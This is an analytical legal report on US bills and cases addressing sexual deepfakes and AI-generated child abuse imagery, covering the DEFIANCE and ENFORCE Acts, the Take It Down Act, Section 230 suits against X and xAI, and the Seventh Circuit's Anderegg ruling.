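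That leaves about 400,000 reports, which NCMEC divided into five categories. More than 7,000 involved users who had generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM, and more than 30,000 involved users who had tried to generate it. Together these are about 2.5% of the 1.5 million. About 12,000 more involved CSAM that companies had identified in training data.

Even without Amazon, the 2025 total was about six times the 2024 total. Some of the increase probably came from more abuse, and some came from more companies looking for it and labeling AI's role. A single offender can also prompt many reports, and most victims who learn of an image never contact the center. The 1.5 million figure is therefore poor support for the ENFORCE Act, which deals with people who produce or hold AI-generated material. The 37,000 reports about making, holding or trying to make such images are more relevant, and they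 are still a serious caseload.

### Women in Congress

Supporters of the DEFIANCE Act often mention that legislators are themselves victims of sexual deepfakes. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, reported that it had searched deepfake websites for the names of members of Congress and found sexual material depicting 25 women, or about 1 in 6 congresswomen, and one man. In November 2026, when Paris Hilton went to the Capitol to ask for a House vote, her team put the number of congresswomen affected at 83 of 156, or 53%.

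At the 2024 rate, 26 of 156 women would have been affected, so the newer figure is more than three times as high. Real growth is plausible, since Grok made it free and easy to sexualize any photograph on X between the two counts. But a change of method could produce the same increase. A count would be higher if it covered social media as well as dedicated deepfake sites, included bikini pictures, or included everyone ever targeted rather than only those whose images were online at one time.

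The two figures together do not establish that the abuse has tripled. There is no sign that Hilton's team repeated the 2024 search on the same sites with the same definition, which would be necessary to separate growth from a difference in method. The 1 in 6 is best read as a minimum for late 2024. Neither figure indicates the risk to women in general, because members of Congress have political enemies and thousands of photographs online. Their rate in 2024 was already more than four times the 3.8% that women reported in Henry's survey.

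## The DEFIANCE Act and the record of existing remedies

The DEFIANCE Act would leave enforcement to victims. It creates no crime and gives no agency new powers, so it would help only people who can find the person responsible, sue in federal court and collect what the court awards. Victims have had a similar right to sue over real intimate images since October 2022, and prosecutors have been able to use the Take It Down Act since May 2025. Experience under those two laws gives some idea of how much the bill would add.

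### Which images the bill covers

The 2022 law, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, lets people sue anyone who discloses an intimate image of them without their consent. The bill before the U.S. Congress would amend it to cover "intimate digital forgeries" as well. An image counts as one if it meets all of these conditions:

- It shows an identifiable person. Viewers may recognize the person by face or by a distinctive feature such as a birthmark, or from accompanying information such as a name in the caption.
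- It misrepresents the person or the sexual content.
- Someone made or altered it with AI, other software or other technical means.
- A reasonable person looking at it as a whole could not tell it from an authentic picture, which is also the test in the Take It Down Act.

A label saying that the image is fake is no defense. Without that rule, a defendant could argue that a clear "AI-generated" caption meant no reasonable person would think the picture was real. According to the bill's findings, labels do not reduce the harm to the person shown.

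The image must also be intimate, meaning it shows certain kinds of nudity, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. That excludes many of the Grok pictures. Durbin told the Senate that AI can "undress someone to show them in lingerie," but such a picture alone would not give that person a claim under his bill.

The bill would also correct a drafting mistake that affects real images. The 2022 law mentions sexually explicit conduct only inside a clause about bodily fluids, so it is unclear whether such conduct counts on its own. The bill would put such conduct in a separate clause.

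### What the defendant must have done

The 2022 law covers only disclosure. For forgeries, the bill goes further.

| What the defendant did with the forgery | Could the person shown sue? |
|---|---|
| Shared it | Yes |
| Made it, intending to share it | Yes |
| Made it and kept it | Yes, if the maker knew or recklessly ignored that this harmed the person or was likely to |
| Asked for it and received it | Yes |
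| Kept a copy, intending to share it | Yes |
| Received it unasked and kept it | No |
| Threatened to share a forgery that does not exist | No |

In every case marked "yes," the defendant must have acted knowingly and either known or recklessly disregarded that the person shown did not consent. Recklessness usually means consciously disregarding a substantial risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images*. Someone who makes a sexual image from a stranger's vacation photographs without asking her could hardly claim to have thought she consented, but someone who reposts a video honestly believing it shows a willing performer would have a better defense.

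The DEFIANCE Act does not list threats to distribute an image among the grounds for a suit, although UA.News' *Paris Hilton urges US House to pass deepfake bill* included them. A blackmailer who had made the forgery, or held it and meant to share it, would still be liable, but a bluff alone would not create liability. The Take It Down Act deals with threats directly.

The exceptions in the 2022 law would carry over. They protect good-faith disclosures to police, courts and doctors, disclosures meant to help the person shown, and disclosures about matters of public concern. Another exception bars suits over commercial pornography unless it was produced by force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. The bill applies this exception to forgeries too, so a defendant could argue that a deepfake putting a victim's face on a performer's body is still commercial pornography. A court would probably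 reject the argument, because the bill's findings give this kind of image as an example of the harm.

### Damages, court orders and time limits

A plaintiff who wins could claim either actual damages or liquidated damages, which the 2022 law already sets at $150,000. The bill would raise liquidated damages to $250,000 if the defendant acted in connection with actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment of the person shown, or if the defendant's conduct directly caused someone else to commit or attempt one of those acts.

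Actual damages would include the defendant's profits from the image. The plaintiff would only have to prove gross revenue, and the defendant would have to prove any expenses and any income from other sources. The court could also award punitive damages, which the bill does not cap, and make the defendant pay the plaintiff's reasonable legal fees.

Judges could order a defendant to delete the image or stop displaying it, including by a temporary order before trial. They could also seal documents that identify the plaintiff, keep the images in the court's custody and let her use a pseudonym. The judge decides whether to grant these protections, so a plaintiff could not be certain of anonymity when she filed the case.

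Victims would have 10 years to sue from the day they reasonably discover the violation or turn 18, whichever is later. A girl who learned of a forgery at 14 could sue until she was 28. A guardian, relative or other suitable person could also sue on behalf of a minor, but the defendant could not take that role. A victim could not collect under the bill from someone who already faces a judgment for the same image under a separate federal law for sexually exploited children.

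The bill does not specify whether it applies to conduct before its enactment. Courts generally presume that a law creating new liability does not apply to earlier conduct unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. People whose images Grok altered in January 2026 therefore probably could not use the bill to sue the users who requested the alterations, but they might be able to sue anyone who shared the images again after it became law.

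### An invented case

Suppose Mark makes a realistic fake sex video of Dana, a former colleague. He captions it "AI-generated," publishes it on a paid channel, and sends the link to people she works with. Dana discovers it on March 1, 2028, after the bill has become law.

Dana's face makes her identifiable, the video looks real, and the caption does not matter. Mark never asked for her consent, so he was at least reckless about whether she consented. She can sue him for making the video with intent to share it and for sharing it, and she has until March 1, 2038, to file.

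The channel brought in $12,000. Mark proves that he had $2,000 in expenses and that $6,000 of the remainder came from unrelated videos, so his profit from Dana's image was $4,000. Dana lost $9,000 in wages and paid $6,000 for therapy. Her actual damages, including Mark's profit, are therefore $19,000, and she is better off claiming the $150,000. If the court finds that Mark was harassing her when he sent the link to her colleagues, she can claim $250,000. With legal fees of $70,000, Mark would owe $220,000 or $320,000, before any punitive damages.

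A customer who asked Mark for the video and received it could also be liable. The bill does not specify whether Dana could collect the full liquidated sum from each defendant, or collect it more than once from a defendant who made several forgeries.

### Could victims sue X?

In the Congressional Record for January 13, 2026, Durbin complained that X had neither stopped Grok from making sexualized images nor removed them. He said the bill would let victims sue the company for "such reckless misconduct." On the same day, ITIF (2026) praised the bill as a way to govern AI "without overreach." Press accounts differed on whether the bill would apply to platforms. Engadget's *Senate passes Defiance Act for a second time to address Grok deepfakes* reported that victims could sue those who "create and host" deepfakes, while the Bloomberg Government commentary *Paris Hilton Is the Legal Voice We Need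 for Deepfake Concerns* argued that the bill preserved the platforms' immunity.

The bill allows suits against "any person," a term that in federal statutes normally includes companies, but *Durbin Successfully Passes Bill To Combat Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfake Images*, from Sen. Durbin's office, described suits against "individuals." Durbin's floor speech also misstated the standard of fault. Under the bill, the defendant must have knowingly made, shared or solicited the forgery, but need only have been reckless about consent.

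The Bloomberg Government commentary is almost certainly right about images that users upload. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of content that someone else provided. In February 2026 Chief Judge Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, applied it to a claim under the law that the DEFIANCE Act would amend. According to Reason's *X and XXX (but No XX)* (2026), a man who sold sexual videos of himself sued X after someone copied and posted them there. He had told X that he did not consent. O'Connor ruled that Section 230 protected X, and that the claim was also barred by an exception for commercial pornography in the law the man sued under.

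The DEFIANCE Act would not change the first of those rulings. The bill does not mention Section 230, and one clause provides that it does not limit other federal law. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property claims, but O'Connor held that the 2022 law protects privacy, and a clause in the DEFIANCE Act disclaims any effect on intellectual property law. Other courts do not have to follow O'Connor, but his reasoning would apply equally to a forgery that a user uploaded.

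Plaintiffs sometimes get around Section 230 by suing a platform over something other than publishing. Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face Child Sex Abuse Reporting Claims, 9th Circuit Rules* reports that a federal appeals court held X immune from much of a suit over child sexual abuse material but revived claims that X failed to report the material promptly. The court reasoned that the reporting duty did not require X to search its platform. This approach would be hard to use under the DEFIANCE Act, because a claim that a platform "disclosed" a user's forgery is a claim about publishing.

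Durbin's case is stronger for images that Grok generated. Section 230 covers content from someone else, and a company whose software created the picture may be unable to argue that the user provided it. Courts had not settled the question at the start of the Grok scandal, when Swift (2026) described it in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) discusses a later ruling, *Bouck*, in which a judge let claims against a social media platform proceed on the theory that its AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. But the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and the ruling does not bind other courts.

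Even without Section 230, a plaintiff would have to show that the company "knowingly" produced or disclosed the forgery. xAI could reply that its software acted on a user's request and that no employee knew the particular image existed. The plaintiff could answer that the company kept the feature running after thousands of such images had appeared in public. The bill does not specify whether such general knowledge is enough. So Durbin may be right about xAI as the maker of Grok, but his bill would not cover his complaint that X left users' images online, because that concerns hosting.

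Congress could resolve the point through a separate House bill, the Deepfake Liability Act. According to the Office of Rep. Auchincloss (2025), the bill would make platforms' Section 230 protection depend on how they respond to complaints about abusive deepfakes, and would exclude AI-generated content from that protection.

State law already gives some victims a claim, and people are suing xAI without the DEFIANCE Act, so Durbin went too far when he also told the Senate that victims currently have "no civil legal remedy." KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* covered a proposed class action by four people who said Grok had generated sexualized images of them. In September a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas (Konnath, 2026, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator who has spoken publicly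 about such images of herself, brought her own suit in New York. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design* discusses her case as a test of whether courts will treat a harmful AI system as a defective product. If they do, plaintiffs could hold AI companies liable without proving that anyone knew about a particular image.

### The objection that the bill was too broad

In June 2024 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming blocked an earlier version of the DEFIANCE Act by objecting to Durbin's request for unanimous consent. She supported the bill's aim but thought it was too broad and feared it could hold back American innovation.

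The Senate passed the bill with changes on July 23, according to Congress Docket's *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024). The changes may have satisfied Lummis, who could have blocked the bill again and did not, but they did not alter its basic design. AGORA's *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024) summarizes the bill as first introduced, which already included a right to sue over AI-made intimate images, specified damages, privacy protections and a 10-year time limit. All of these remain in the 2026 text.

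The wording of the *DEFIANCE Act* has also changed since 2024. The earlier Senate-passed text used "digital forgery," while the current one uses "intimate digital forgery." The new term is clearer but no narrower, because the old definition was also limited to intimate images. Neither version would apply to a deepfake of a politician giving a speech.

Lummis's objection still has some force against the provision on people who make a forgery and keep it. The 2026 text allows a suit only if the maker knew or recklessly ignored that making the image was likely to harm the person shown. It does not specify how likely that harm must be when the image stays on a private computer. The person shown might never learn of it, but a roommate could find it or a hacker could steal it. A defendant could also argue that the First Amendment protects a private image, much as it protects a private drawing.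 If a court agreed, a clause in the bill would keep its other provisions in force.

The concern about innovation depends on the unsettled question of whether the maker of an AI tool "knowingly" produces what its users request. If courts decide that it does, companies that sell image generators would face a real risk of liability and would have to restrict their products. Otherwise, the bill would have little effect on them.

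The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a group that defends civil liberties online, took the opposite view from Lummis. Its *DEFIANCE Act Endorsement Letter* (2024), also from June 2024, argued that intimate images can do lasting psychological, financial and reputational damage, and that domestic abusers and others use them to silence people. CDT blamed advanced, easy-to-use AI and "unscrupulous app developers" for making the abuse easier, and welcomed the bill as an improvement to an existing right to sue creators and distributors. The bill addresses only part of that concern, because it is much clearer about how it applies to people who use an app than to developers who sell one.

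CDT had supported the version of the bill that Lummis blocked, and it still supported the bill after the Senate amended it. In December 2024, it signed Encode's *Open Letter The DEFIANCE Act* (2024), which urged the House to pass the amended bill. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, also signed. It would have had good reason not to sign if it had expected the bill to expose software companies to many lawsuits.

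### Suits under the 2022 law

The 2022 law is the closest precedent for the DEFIANCE Act. It offers the same $150,000 in damages and similar court orders, and it also requires victims to find and sue the person responsible. The main difference is that a sexual deepfake has more possible suspects, because anyone with a photograph of a person can make one. Most people who leak a real intimate image had to obtain it first, often from the victim, which narrows the list.

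A 2024 case shows the law working against a known defendant. A woman asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies before trial. To get one, a plaintiff must show that she is likely to win, that she would suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of hardship favors her and that it would serve the public interest. The court found that she was likely to win under the 2022 law. The defendant disputed her account by cross-examining her but offered no evidence of his own.

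Speed matters in these cases because an image can spread while the parties wait for trial. The DEFIANCE Act would strengthen this part of the law by letting judges order a defendant to delete or destroy an image as well as stop displaying it. Such an order doesn't depend on the defendant's wealth, though it can't bind strangers who have already saved copies.

In the Texas case, the plaintiff sued X instead of the person who had copied his videos, and the suit failed. These two cases suggest that the law works best against a defendant the victim can name, but they are too few to show how often plaintiffs win or how many receive the $150,000. A victim considering a suit would most want to know how many are paid, because a court can award the full sum against someone who never pays any of it.

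### Enforcement of the Take It Down Act

James Strahler became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act when he pleaded guilty. According to Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*, the Justice Department announced his conviction and another new criminal case around the time the platforms' removal duty took effect in May 2026. Because he admitted the offense, no jury had to decide whether the images looked real enough to count as forgeries or whether he meant to cause harm, so those parts of the law still need testing at trial.

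Federal officers also obtained a warrant to seize two web domains that were publishing forged intimate images. Mondaq's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* described the related case as a criminal action involving the websites. Seizing a domain can take a site offline for everyone, even if its operator is abroad. A plaintiff under the DEFIANCE Act could ask for an order against the operator, but would first have to find and serve that person.

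The first conviction under the Take It Down Act came about a year after it was signed. The delay is unsurprising, since prosecutors could charge only conduct after May 19, 2025, and federal cases often take many months. But prosecutors will never take every case. UA.News reported that supporters of the DEFIANCE Act told CNBC the current law relies too heavily on prosecutors. A civil right would let a victim sue when a prosecutor had declined the case or had not replied.

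A criminal case has advantages for the victim too. The government pays for the investigation and can use search warrants to identify an anonymous suspect. A conviction for publishing a forgery also brings mandatory restitution. In the invented case above, restitution might cover Dana's $15,000 in lost wages and therapy costs, but she would not get the $150,000.

Enforcement of the removal duty has produced more letters and guidance than visible penalties. The FTC (2026) began enforcing the duty on May 19, a week after its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Reddit, Snapchat and other large companies. The agency also published guidance for victims and businesses. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reported that the agency had sent warning letters to 12 unnamed websites offering "nudify" tools and threatened penalties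 of up to $53,088 per offense.

The Act's removal duty may not cover some of those sites. It applies to images that people have published, and a tool that only gives the user a fake nude may not be publishing anything. The FTC would have a stronger case against a site that also displayed the results or let users share them.

In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still inviting complaints about platforms that had not acted within 48 hours. The FTC does not appear to have sued or fined any platform under the Act by early December. Platforms may mostly be complying, or the agency may still be building its cases. It is impossible to tell without figures on how many requests platforms received and how many they met on time.

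The 48 hours begin when a platform receives a "valid" request, but Mondaq noted that the Act does not make clear whether a request is valid as soon as it contains the required information or only if the image really is nonconsensual. The second reading would give platforms a reason to delay removal while they investigated. Accepting any complete request would get images down faster but would also make false requests more effective.

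Some supporters of the DEFIANCE Act have argued that the earlier law is too weak. In Axios' *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action* (2026), the Sexual Violence Prevention Association said it was "not doing enough to cover this." The association made this comment in January, four months before platforms had to comply with the removal duty, so it could not yet judge how the duty works in practice. The complaint was still fair in that the earlier law gives victims no right to sue anyone, and FTC penalties go to the government.

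### Anonymous defendants, unpaid judgments and legal costs

According to the bill's findings, victims may be unable to determine who made an image, but its operative provisions create no new way to find out. A plaintiff would have to use the existing procedure, which is to sue an unnamed defendant, ask the court for permission to demand account records from the platform, and often make a second demand to an internet provider to match an IP address to a name. Judges may first require evidence that the claim is sound, because the First Amendment partly protects anonymous speakers. The records may lead only to a false name, a shared connection or a company in a country that does not enforce American court orders.

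This would often matter, since most victims in the survey by Nicola Henry and her colleagues had never dealt with the perpetrator in person. A victim who knows only an online account still has a chance of identifying the perpetrator, because an account on a large American platform leaves records. But extortionists have strong reasons to hide their identities, and victims who are paying or pleading with one usually need help faster than a lawsuit can provide.

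The 10-year limit would give victims time to investigate, but the period would start when they discover the violation, even if they have not yet identified the person behind it. Aikey (2026) argues for the bill in a law review article but treats offenders' anonymity as a problem that survivors would still face after it passes. That problem is a reason to add better tools for identifying offenders, but a weak reason to deny a claim to victims who already know who did it.

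A large judgment against a poor defendant can take many years to collect. In the invented case, suppose Mark has $16,000 in savings and takes home $48,000 a year. Federal law generally limits what a creditor of this kind can take from wages to 25% of take-home pay, which is $12,000 a year for him. After taking his savings, Dana would need 17 years to collect $220,000 and more than 25 years to collect $320,000, even without interest. Some states protect more of a debtor's wages. Bankruptcy would not necessarily wipe out the debt, because federal law preserves debts for willful and malicious injury. But Dana might have to prove that Mark meant to injure her, and bankruptcy might erase a judgment based only on recklessness.

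The problem is greater when the defendant is a teenager. The bill sets no minimum age for defendants and no smaller liquidated sum for a 15-year-old who made an image of a classmate. Most teenagers couldn't pay $150,000, and parents do not automatically owe their children's debts. The victim's family might therefore use the threat of a judgment mainly to obtain a settlement, deletion of the images and a promise to stay away, which could matter more to the victim than money. The threat could also put heavy pressure on an accused child who has a plausible defense.

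Plaintiffs face legal costs before any of this. The right to recover lawyers' fees helps only a plaintiff who wins against someone able to pay, and a lawyer who works for a share of the award will check the defendant's assets before taking the case. The fixed damages reduce the cost somewhat, since the plaintiff does not have to hire experts to value her distress in money. Some victims can get free help, and the Department of Justice's *Sharing of Intimate Images Without Consent* lists legal aid groups and bar associations for people suing under the 2022 law.

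Suing a company can be far more expensive than suing an individual. In the San José case, the plaintiffs had to fight over where to hold the trial and whether they could keep their names private. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reported that the judge let them use pseudonyms, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable. The DEFIANCE Act would give future plaintiffs an express basis for the same request, but it would not help with disputes over where to sue, like the one St. Clair faces. xAI sued her in Texas, alleging that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York. In October a judge refused to dismiss the company's case (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*), so she now has to pay for litigation in two states.

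Supporters reply that the right to sue can deter abuse even if few victims use it. Fight for the Future (2024), a digital-rights group, argued that the bill would make anyone tempted to use AI for abuse "think twice." Deterrence is most plausible for people who have a job and a home and whose name the victim knows, such as a former partner. It is less plausible for a teenager who has never heard of the law, or for an extortionist who does not expect to be found. Nobody has yet shown that the 2022 law reduced the sharing of real images, which would be the most relevant evidence.

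They also argue that the bill would give victims control. A plaintiff could decide whether to sue, what to ask for and when to settle, without having to persuade a prosecutor to prioritize her case. This argument holds even if the bill deters nobody, and it is the best reason to expect some benefit from the bill. The benefit would go mainly to victims who know the offender, can find a lawyer and want a court order or a settlement as much as a payment.

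Paris Hilton made a related argument at the Capitol in November. CBS News quoted her as saying that if this could happen to someone with her resources, a young girl facing it alone would feel powerless. A girl without Hilton's resources would also find it harder to sue. UA.News reported that Loti AI, where Hilton leads advocacy, had found more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her and helped remove more than 60,000. Even Hilton could not realistically sue the makers of that many images one at a time, and she did not have to identify their makers to get images removed.

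## The ENFORCE Act and the constitutional limits on banning AI-generated child abuse imagery

Unlike the DEFIANCE Act, the ENFORCE Act deals with criminal cases and would change how federal prosecutors and courts handle sexual images of children. Its effect depends largely on whether an image shows a real child, because the First Amendment leaves the government much more power to punish sexual images of real children than of children who do not exist.

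### Real and invented children

Sexual images of children made with AI fall into three groups:

- altered photographs, in which someone has used software to make a picture of a real child sexual;
- generated images of a real child, in which the whole picture is artificial but viewers can recognize the child;
- virtual images, which look like a child but show nobody who exists.

The National Association of Attorneys General's *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* describes a lawsuit that a 16-year-old girl filed in New Jersey in 2025 against the developer of ClothOff, a nudify app. She alleged that classmates had used the app to alter Instagram photographs of her at 14.

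Federal law treats altered photographs and generated images of a real child in much the same way. Its definition of child pornography includes images "created, adapted, or modified" so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Prosecutors must show that the child is recognizable as an actual person, but they do not have to prove the child's identity.

For virtual images, prosecutors mainly use section 1466A of title 18, the federal criminal code. It bans obscene depictions of minors in sexually explicit conduct, even if the minor does not exist. An image is obscene only if it appeals to a degrading interest in sex by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

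It can be hard to tell whether an image is virtual. AI models learn from pictures of real people, and the National Association of Attorneys General considers it an open question whether a generated image could identifiably depict a child whose picture was in the training data.

### What the bill would change for images of real children

Section 2252A(a)(7) currently makes it a crime to distribute an "adapted or modified" sexual image of an identifiable minor, or to produce one with intent to distribute it. The text that the Senate sent to the House would replace that offense with a broader one that no longer requires prosecutors to prove the maker intended to distribute the image. The new offense would also use the definition that includes "created" images, so it would clearly cover a picture that AI generated from scratch. Distribution would remain illegal under other paragraphs of the same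 section.

A federal crime of this kind needs a link to interstate or foreign commerce. Under the bill, the link would exist if the materials used to produce the image had crossed a state or national border, as almost any computer has.

The bill would also raise the penalty. The current offense carries up to 15 years in prison, with no minimum. The bill would apply the range for distributing CSAM, which is 5 to 20 years for a first offense and 15 to 40 years for someone with a prior conviction for a similar crime.

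Prosecutors can already bring a charge of possessing child pornography against someone who makes such an image and keeps it. That charge usually carries up to 10 years in prison for a first offense. The bill would close a gap in the production offense, but its larger practical effect would be a heavier sentence. An 18-year-old who made a sexually explicit fake of a 17-year-old classmate and showed it to nobody could face a minimum of five years. Prosecutors could choose a lesser charge, but the bill has no exception for people close in age.

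The ENFORCE Act also has no exception for safety testing. AI companies need to know whether their systems can be made to produce CSAM, but the National Association of Attorneys General points out that federal law does not protect testers who produce it in good faith. Under the Act, a tester who generated an explicit image of a real child could not defend against the production charge by showing that nobody meant to distribute it.

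### What the bill would change for obscene images

The rest of the bill would change the consequences of a charge or conviction under section 1466A, but not the definition of the crime.

| Rule | Obscene images now | Under the ENFORCE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for bringing charges | Generally 5 years | None |
| Federal sex-offender registration | Section 1466A is not on the list of offenses that require it | Section 1466A is on the list |
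| Custody of the images during the case | No rule specific to this offense | The government or the court keeps them |
| Detention before trial | No presumption | Presumption of detention, except for simple possession |
| Supervision after prison | Usually up to 3 years | 5 years to life |

The custody rule would stop defense lawyers from taking copies of the images, although they could examine them at a government facility. A real child who appears in an image would also have a right to access it, as victims already do in child pornography cases.

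A presumption of detention means the defendant stays in jail until trial unless he produces evidence that he is unlikely to flee or endanger anyone. Many of the offenses that now trigger the presumption do so only if there is a "minor victim," and a virtual image has none. The bill would change the list so that offenses under section 1466A trigger the presumption even without a minor victim.

The rewritten list omits the new offense of producing an altered image of a real child, so a person charged only with that would face no presumption of detention, while a person charged with producing an obscene image of an invented child would. It also omits section 2251, the main offense of using a real child to make sexual images, which is on the current list. That omission looks like a drafting mistake. Judges could still detain those defendants, but prosecutors would lose the presumption. If the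 House corrected the text, the Senate would have to pass it again.

Senator John Cornyn of Texas, the bill's lead sponsor, described it more broadly, telling the Senate that people who use AI to create explicit images of minors do not now receive the same penalties as similar offenders who create other child pornography (Congressional Record, 2025). That is true of altered photographs and of the rules in the table. But the prison terms for producing or distributing obscene images are already 5 to 20 years, the same as for distributing CSAM. The bill also would not give all producers the same penalties, since using a real child to make sexual images carries 15 to 30 years for a first offense. The Office of Senator John Cornyn was more exact in its announcement, which described the change for obscene images as "equating the collateral consequences" of the two statutes.

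### From *Stanley* to *Free Speech Coalition*

Four Supreme Court decisions determine how far laws can go in banning AI-generated child abuse imagery. Judge John Lee of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reviewed them in his August 2026 opinion in *United States v. Anderegg*. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces the opinion in full.

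In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing three reels of obscene film that officers had found in his home. It held that a state may regulate obscenity in public but may not punish someone merely for possessing it in the privacy of his home. In later cases, the Court refused to extend this protection to buying, importing or transporting obscene material.

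The Court put child pornography in a separate category in *New York v. Ferber* (1982). States could ban its sale even if it was not obscene, because making it involves abusing a child, its circulation adds to the harm, and sales give people a reason to make more.

In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), police had found four sexual photographs of adolescents in a man's home. He relied on *Stanley*, but the Court rejected that argument because Ohio was trying to protect victims and destroy a market for the pictures, whereas Georgia had been trying to control what a man thought. The Court added that the pictures are a lasting record of the abuse and that offenders use them to seduce other children.

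By 1996 the government could ban real abuse images, even in the home. That year Congress extended the ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. A trade association for the adult entertainment industry challenged the law, and the Supreme Court struck down that provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court reasoned that *Ferber* and *Osborne* depended on harm to real children, and that a virtual image can be made without harming a child.

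The decision did not cover altered photographs, because nobody in the case had challenged the ban on them. The Court said that they "implicate the interests of real children" and so are closer to the images in *Ferber*. Federal appeals courts have since generally upheld convictions for them.

The 1996 law had also covered images that were not obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A, which requires obscenity. That left open whether the government may punish someone for keeping an obscene virtual image at home, which the Supreme Court had never directly decided.

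### The *Anderegg* decision

Steven Anderegg is a software engineer from Holmen, Wisconsin. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), prosecutors allege that he used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. Meta reported in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent apparent AI-generated abuse images to a minor, and investigators traced the account to him.

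Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and separately with transferring such material to a child under 16. The government conceded that the images did not show any actual child. In February 2025 District Judge James Peterson dismissed the possession charge and left the other three in place. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026, a three-judge panel upheld the dismissal.

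The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had moved in interstate commerce and he had downloaded the software from the internet. Judge Lee replied that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the charge still punished what Anderegg kept in his home. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults. Judge Lee found that the decision had depended on where the material was, not what it showed.

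The government then argued that protecting real children justified an exception to *Stanley*, as it had in *Osborne*. It gave four reasons, and the panel held that the Supreme Court had already rejected each of them in *Free Speech Coalition*.

| The government's reason | The Supreme Court's answer in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Offenders may use virtual images to groom children | Speech does not lose protection because it may make a future crime more likely |
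| Such images may make sexual activity with children seem normal | The government would need to show a much stronger and more direct link to abuse |
| A ban would shrink the market for real abuse images | If virtual images were a full substitute, few people would risk prosecution by abusing real children |
| Realistic fakes make it hard to prove that an image shows a real child | The government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech |

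The government's best reply was that section 1466A, unlike the 1996 law, covers only obscene images. Judge Lee answered that the government was still relying on the same reasons it had given for the 1996 law. That answer is the most debatable step in the opinion, because in 2002 the Supreme Court was protecting images that people could lawfully sell and publish, whereas an obscene image is protected only inside the home. The Supreme Court could decide that a weaker justification is enough for obscene images. But *Stanley* treats private possession as a constitutional right in itself, and an appeals court has little freedom to discount it.

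*Free Speech Coalition* left room for better evidence of a link between virtual images and abuse. The panel wrote that the government had merely repeated its earlier arguments, and the judges themselves found the research inconclusive. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reported in 2021 that 43.9% of offenders convicted of possessing child pornography had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offense. That figure covers only convicted offenders and can't show that the images caused the conduct. An earlier commission report found that most research did not suggest that viewing such material causes sex offenses in people without other risk factors.

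Judge Lee also wrote a separate opinion, joined by Judge Joshua Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for more guidance "if an appropriate case should arise." He noted that Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Clarence Thomas had warned in 2002 that realistic computer images might one day make the laws against real abuse images unenforceable. He wrote that, according to some experts, this may already have happened.

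He also raised a problem that the government had not. Researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If developers or users want real abuse images for training, virtual images might increase demand for the real ones, and the reasoning in *Osborne* could apply. The record in Anderegg's case contained too little evidence to decide this.

### What remains illegal

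Some news coverage made the ruling sound much broader than it was. The Federalist (2026) suggested in its headline that child sexual abuse images are acceptable if AI made them, though its article limited the ruling to possession of images that show no real person. Fox 96.9's *First Amendment protects AI child porn, WI judge rules* (2026) reported that the First Amendment protected Anderegg's alleged production of the images, but he still faces the production charge.

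PetaPixel's *Photographer Stops Posting Kids’ Photos* (2026) covered a Texas photographer who removed all identifiable pictures of children from her pages after hearing of the decision. She feared that someone could turn an innocent picture into an abusive one. People do misuse photographs this way, so her caution is understandable, but the ruling does not protect sexual images made from a real child's photograph.

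The decision protects a person only if the image shows no real child and they keep it at home. In El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University pointed out that prosecutors can still charge someone for making such material, downloading it from another person or taking it out of the house. Nearly everyone who has such an image must have made or received it, so there is hardly any legal way to obtain one.

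In *United States v. Yener*, a federal court in Florida applied the condition about the home strictly in January 2026. It accepted the district judge's reasoning in *Anderegg* but refused to dismiss a possession charge, because the defendant's images were on a phone he was carrying at a diner and in a storage unit. The court declined to treat a phone outside the home as equivalent to a home, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Someone who carries a phone containing such images outside the home may therefore lose the protection.

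The Seventh Circuit's ruling binds federal courts only in its three states, and judges elsewhere can disagree. The ruling also covers only how section 1466A applies to Anderegg's possession, so the statute still stands.

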